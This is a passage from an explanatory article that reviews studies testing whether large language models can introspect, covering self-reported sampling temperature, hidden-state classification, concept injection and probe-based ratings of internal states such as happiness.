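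Song and colleagues were responding to Comșa and Shanahan's 2025 paper, *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* The paper describes a model that wrote a sentence and correctly inferred its own temperature, a setting that controls how randomly it picks each token. Comșa and Shanahan considered this a minimal example of introspection because the temperature had caused the report.

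Song and colleagues repeated the test with four models from OpenAI and Google, but varied the kind of sentence they asked for. The models nearly always called their temperature high after writing a "crazy" sentence and low after a "factual" one, whatever the real setting. They were no better at judging their own temperature than at judging another model's from the same prompt and sentence, and did no better than chance at either.

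The data processing inequality explains why a model has no advantage over other readers of its text in estimating its own sampling temperature. The temperature takes effect only after the network has computed its logits. Apart from making the report more or less random, it can influence the report only through the sentence the model has already written. The report therefore cannot contain more information about the temperature than that sentence does.

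Singh and colleagues found the same problem in experiments by Ji-An and colleagues, who had sorted sentences into two groups according to the model's hidden states. After seeing labelled examples, the model could predict the group of a new sentence. But simple classifiers that used only the input embeddings, before the first layer, did as well as the model or better. When Singh and colleagues used groups that did not correspond to the sentences' meaning, the model's accuracy fell almost to that of always choosing the more common group.

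A similar result appeared in tests of models given prompts that contradict what they have learned, such as "Rome is the capital of France". Llama 3 70B predicted with 46% accuracy which of three levels of strength its own learned belief had. A classifier given only two names, such as "France" and "Rome", without the contradictory claim, reached 50%.

In an ordinary conversation, an outside observer can in principle get any information about a model's internal states that the model has. The text determines the hidden states, so someone with the text, the weights and enough computing power could calculate any feature of them. The model's only possible advantage is that it can use this information more easily. Song and colleagues therefore define introspection as a process that gives information about an internal state more reliably than an outsider without special knowledge could get it by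 any process using the same amount of computation or less.

Some evidence suggests that models have such an advantage. Song and colleagues cite work by Binder and colleagues, who found that models trained to predict their own behaviour did so better than other models trained on the same behaviour. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that leading models have privileged access to their own policies (their tendencies to respond in particular ways). Singh and colleagues accept that Binder's result could involve privileged access, but a model might also predict its answer by running the computation that would produce it, without representing anything about its own states.

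A model can't infer an injected concept from the text, because the concept doesn't appear there. This is the main strength of the experiments by Lindsey and by Pearson-Vogel and colleagues. Martorell and Bianchi used the same approach to test models' ratings of their own states, keeping the conversation the same while pushing the hidden states along the direction that each probe measures. The ratings changed significantly in the expected direction in 25 of the 32 combinations of model and state, so they were not based on the text alone.

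But the ratings were not specific to the state being rated. A rating was more strongly associated with its own probe than with the other three in only 9 of the 32 combinations, and chance would give about 8. Models' ratings of their own states were also associated almost as strongly with their ratings of the user as with their ratings of "the assistant". Pushing a model towards happiness may therefore raise a rating by making the whole conversation seem more positive, without the model representing the happiness as its own.

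### What the probes cannot establish

The comparison between ratings and hidden states also depends on what the probes measure. Martorell and Bianchi trained the probes by telling each model to adopt one of two opposing attitudes, such as happy or sad, and finding the direction in its hidden states that separated the two sets of responses. They then shifted the hidden states along these directions and had another model judge which responses sounded happier, more interested, more focused or more impulsive. Its choices were as expected between 63% and 97% of the time. The probes are therefore related to the tone of what the models write.

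A model's tone, like an actor's, may not reflect a lasting internal state. Martorell and Bianchi acknowledge that their probes may measure something close to expressed emotion, and they cite research showing that such probes respond to the emotions of any character in a text. A low wellbeing reading could therefore come from the sadness of the user or of a character in a story the model is writing. The readings also don't show whether the model feels anything, and Martorell and Bianchi take no position on that question.

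The stronger association after the question is similarly ambiguous. The probe reads the same computation that produces the rating, so it may partly detect the number the model is about to give. A model about to answer "8" to a question about happiness might have a state that resembles a happy one for that reason alone. The association was much weaker when the probe's reading followed the question about length, but this doesn't rule out the possibility, because the model was then about to give a different number.

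When a rating and a probe disagree, either may be wrong, or they may measure different things. When researchers inject a concept into a model, they know the correct answer because they chose the concept. For a state that arises during an ordinary conversation, they can only compare the rating with the probe.
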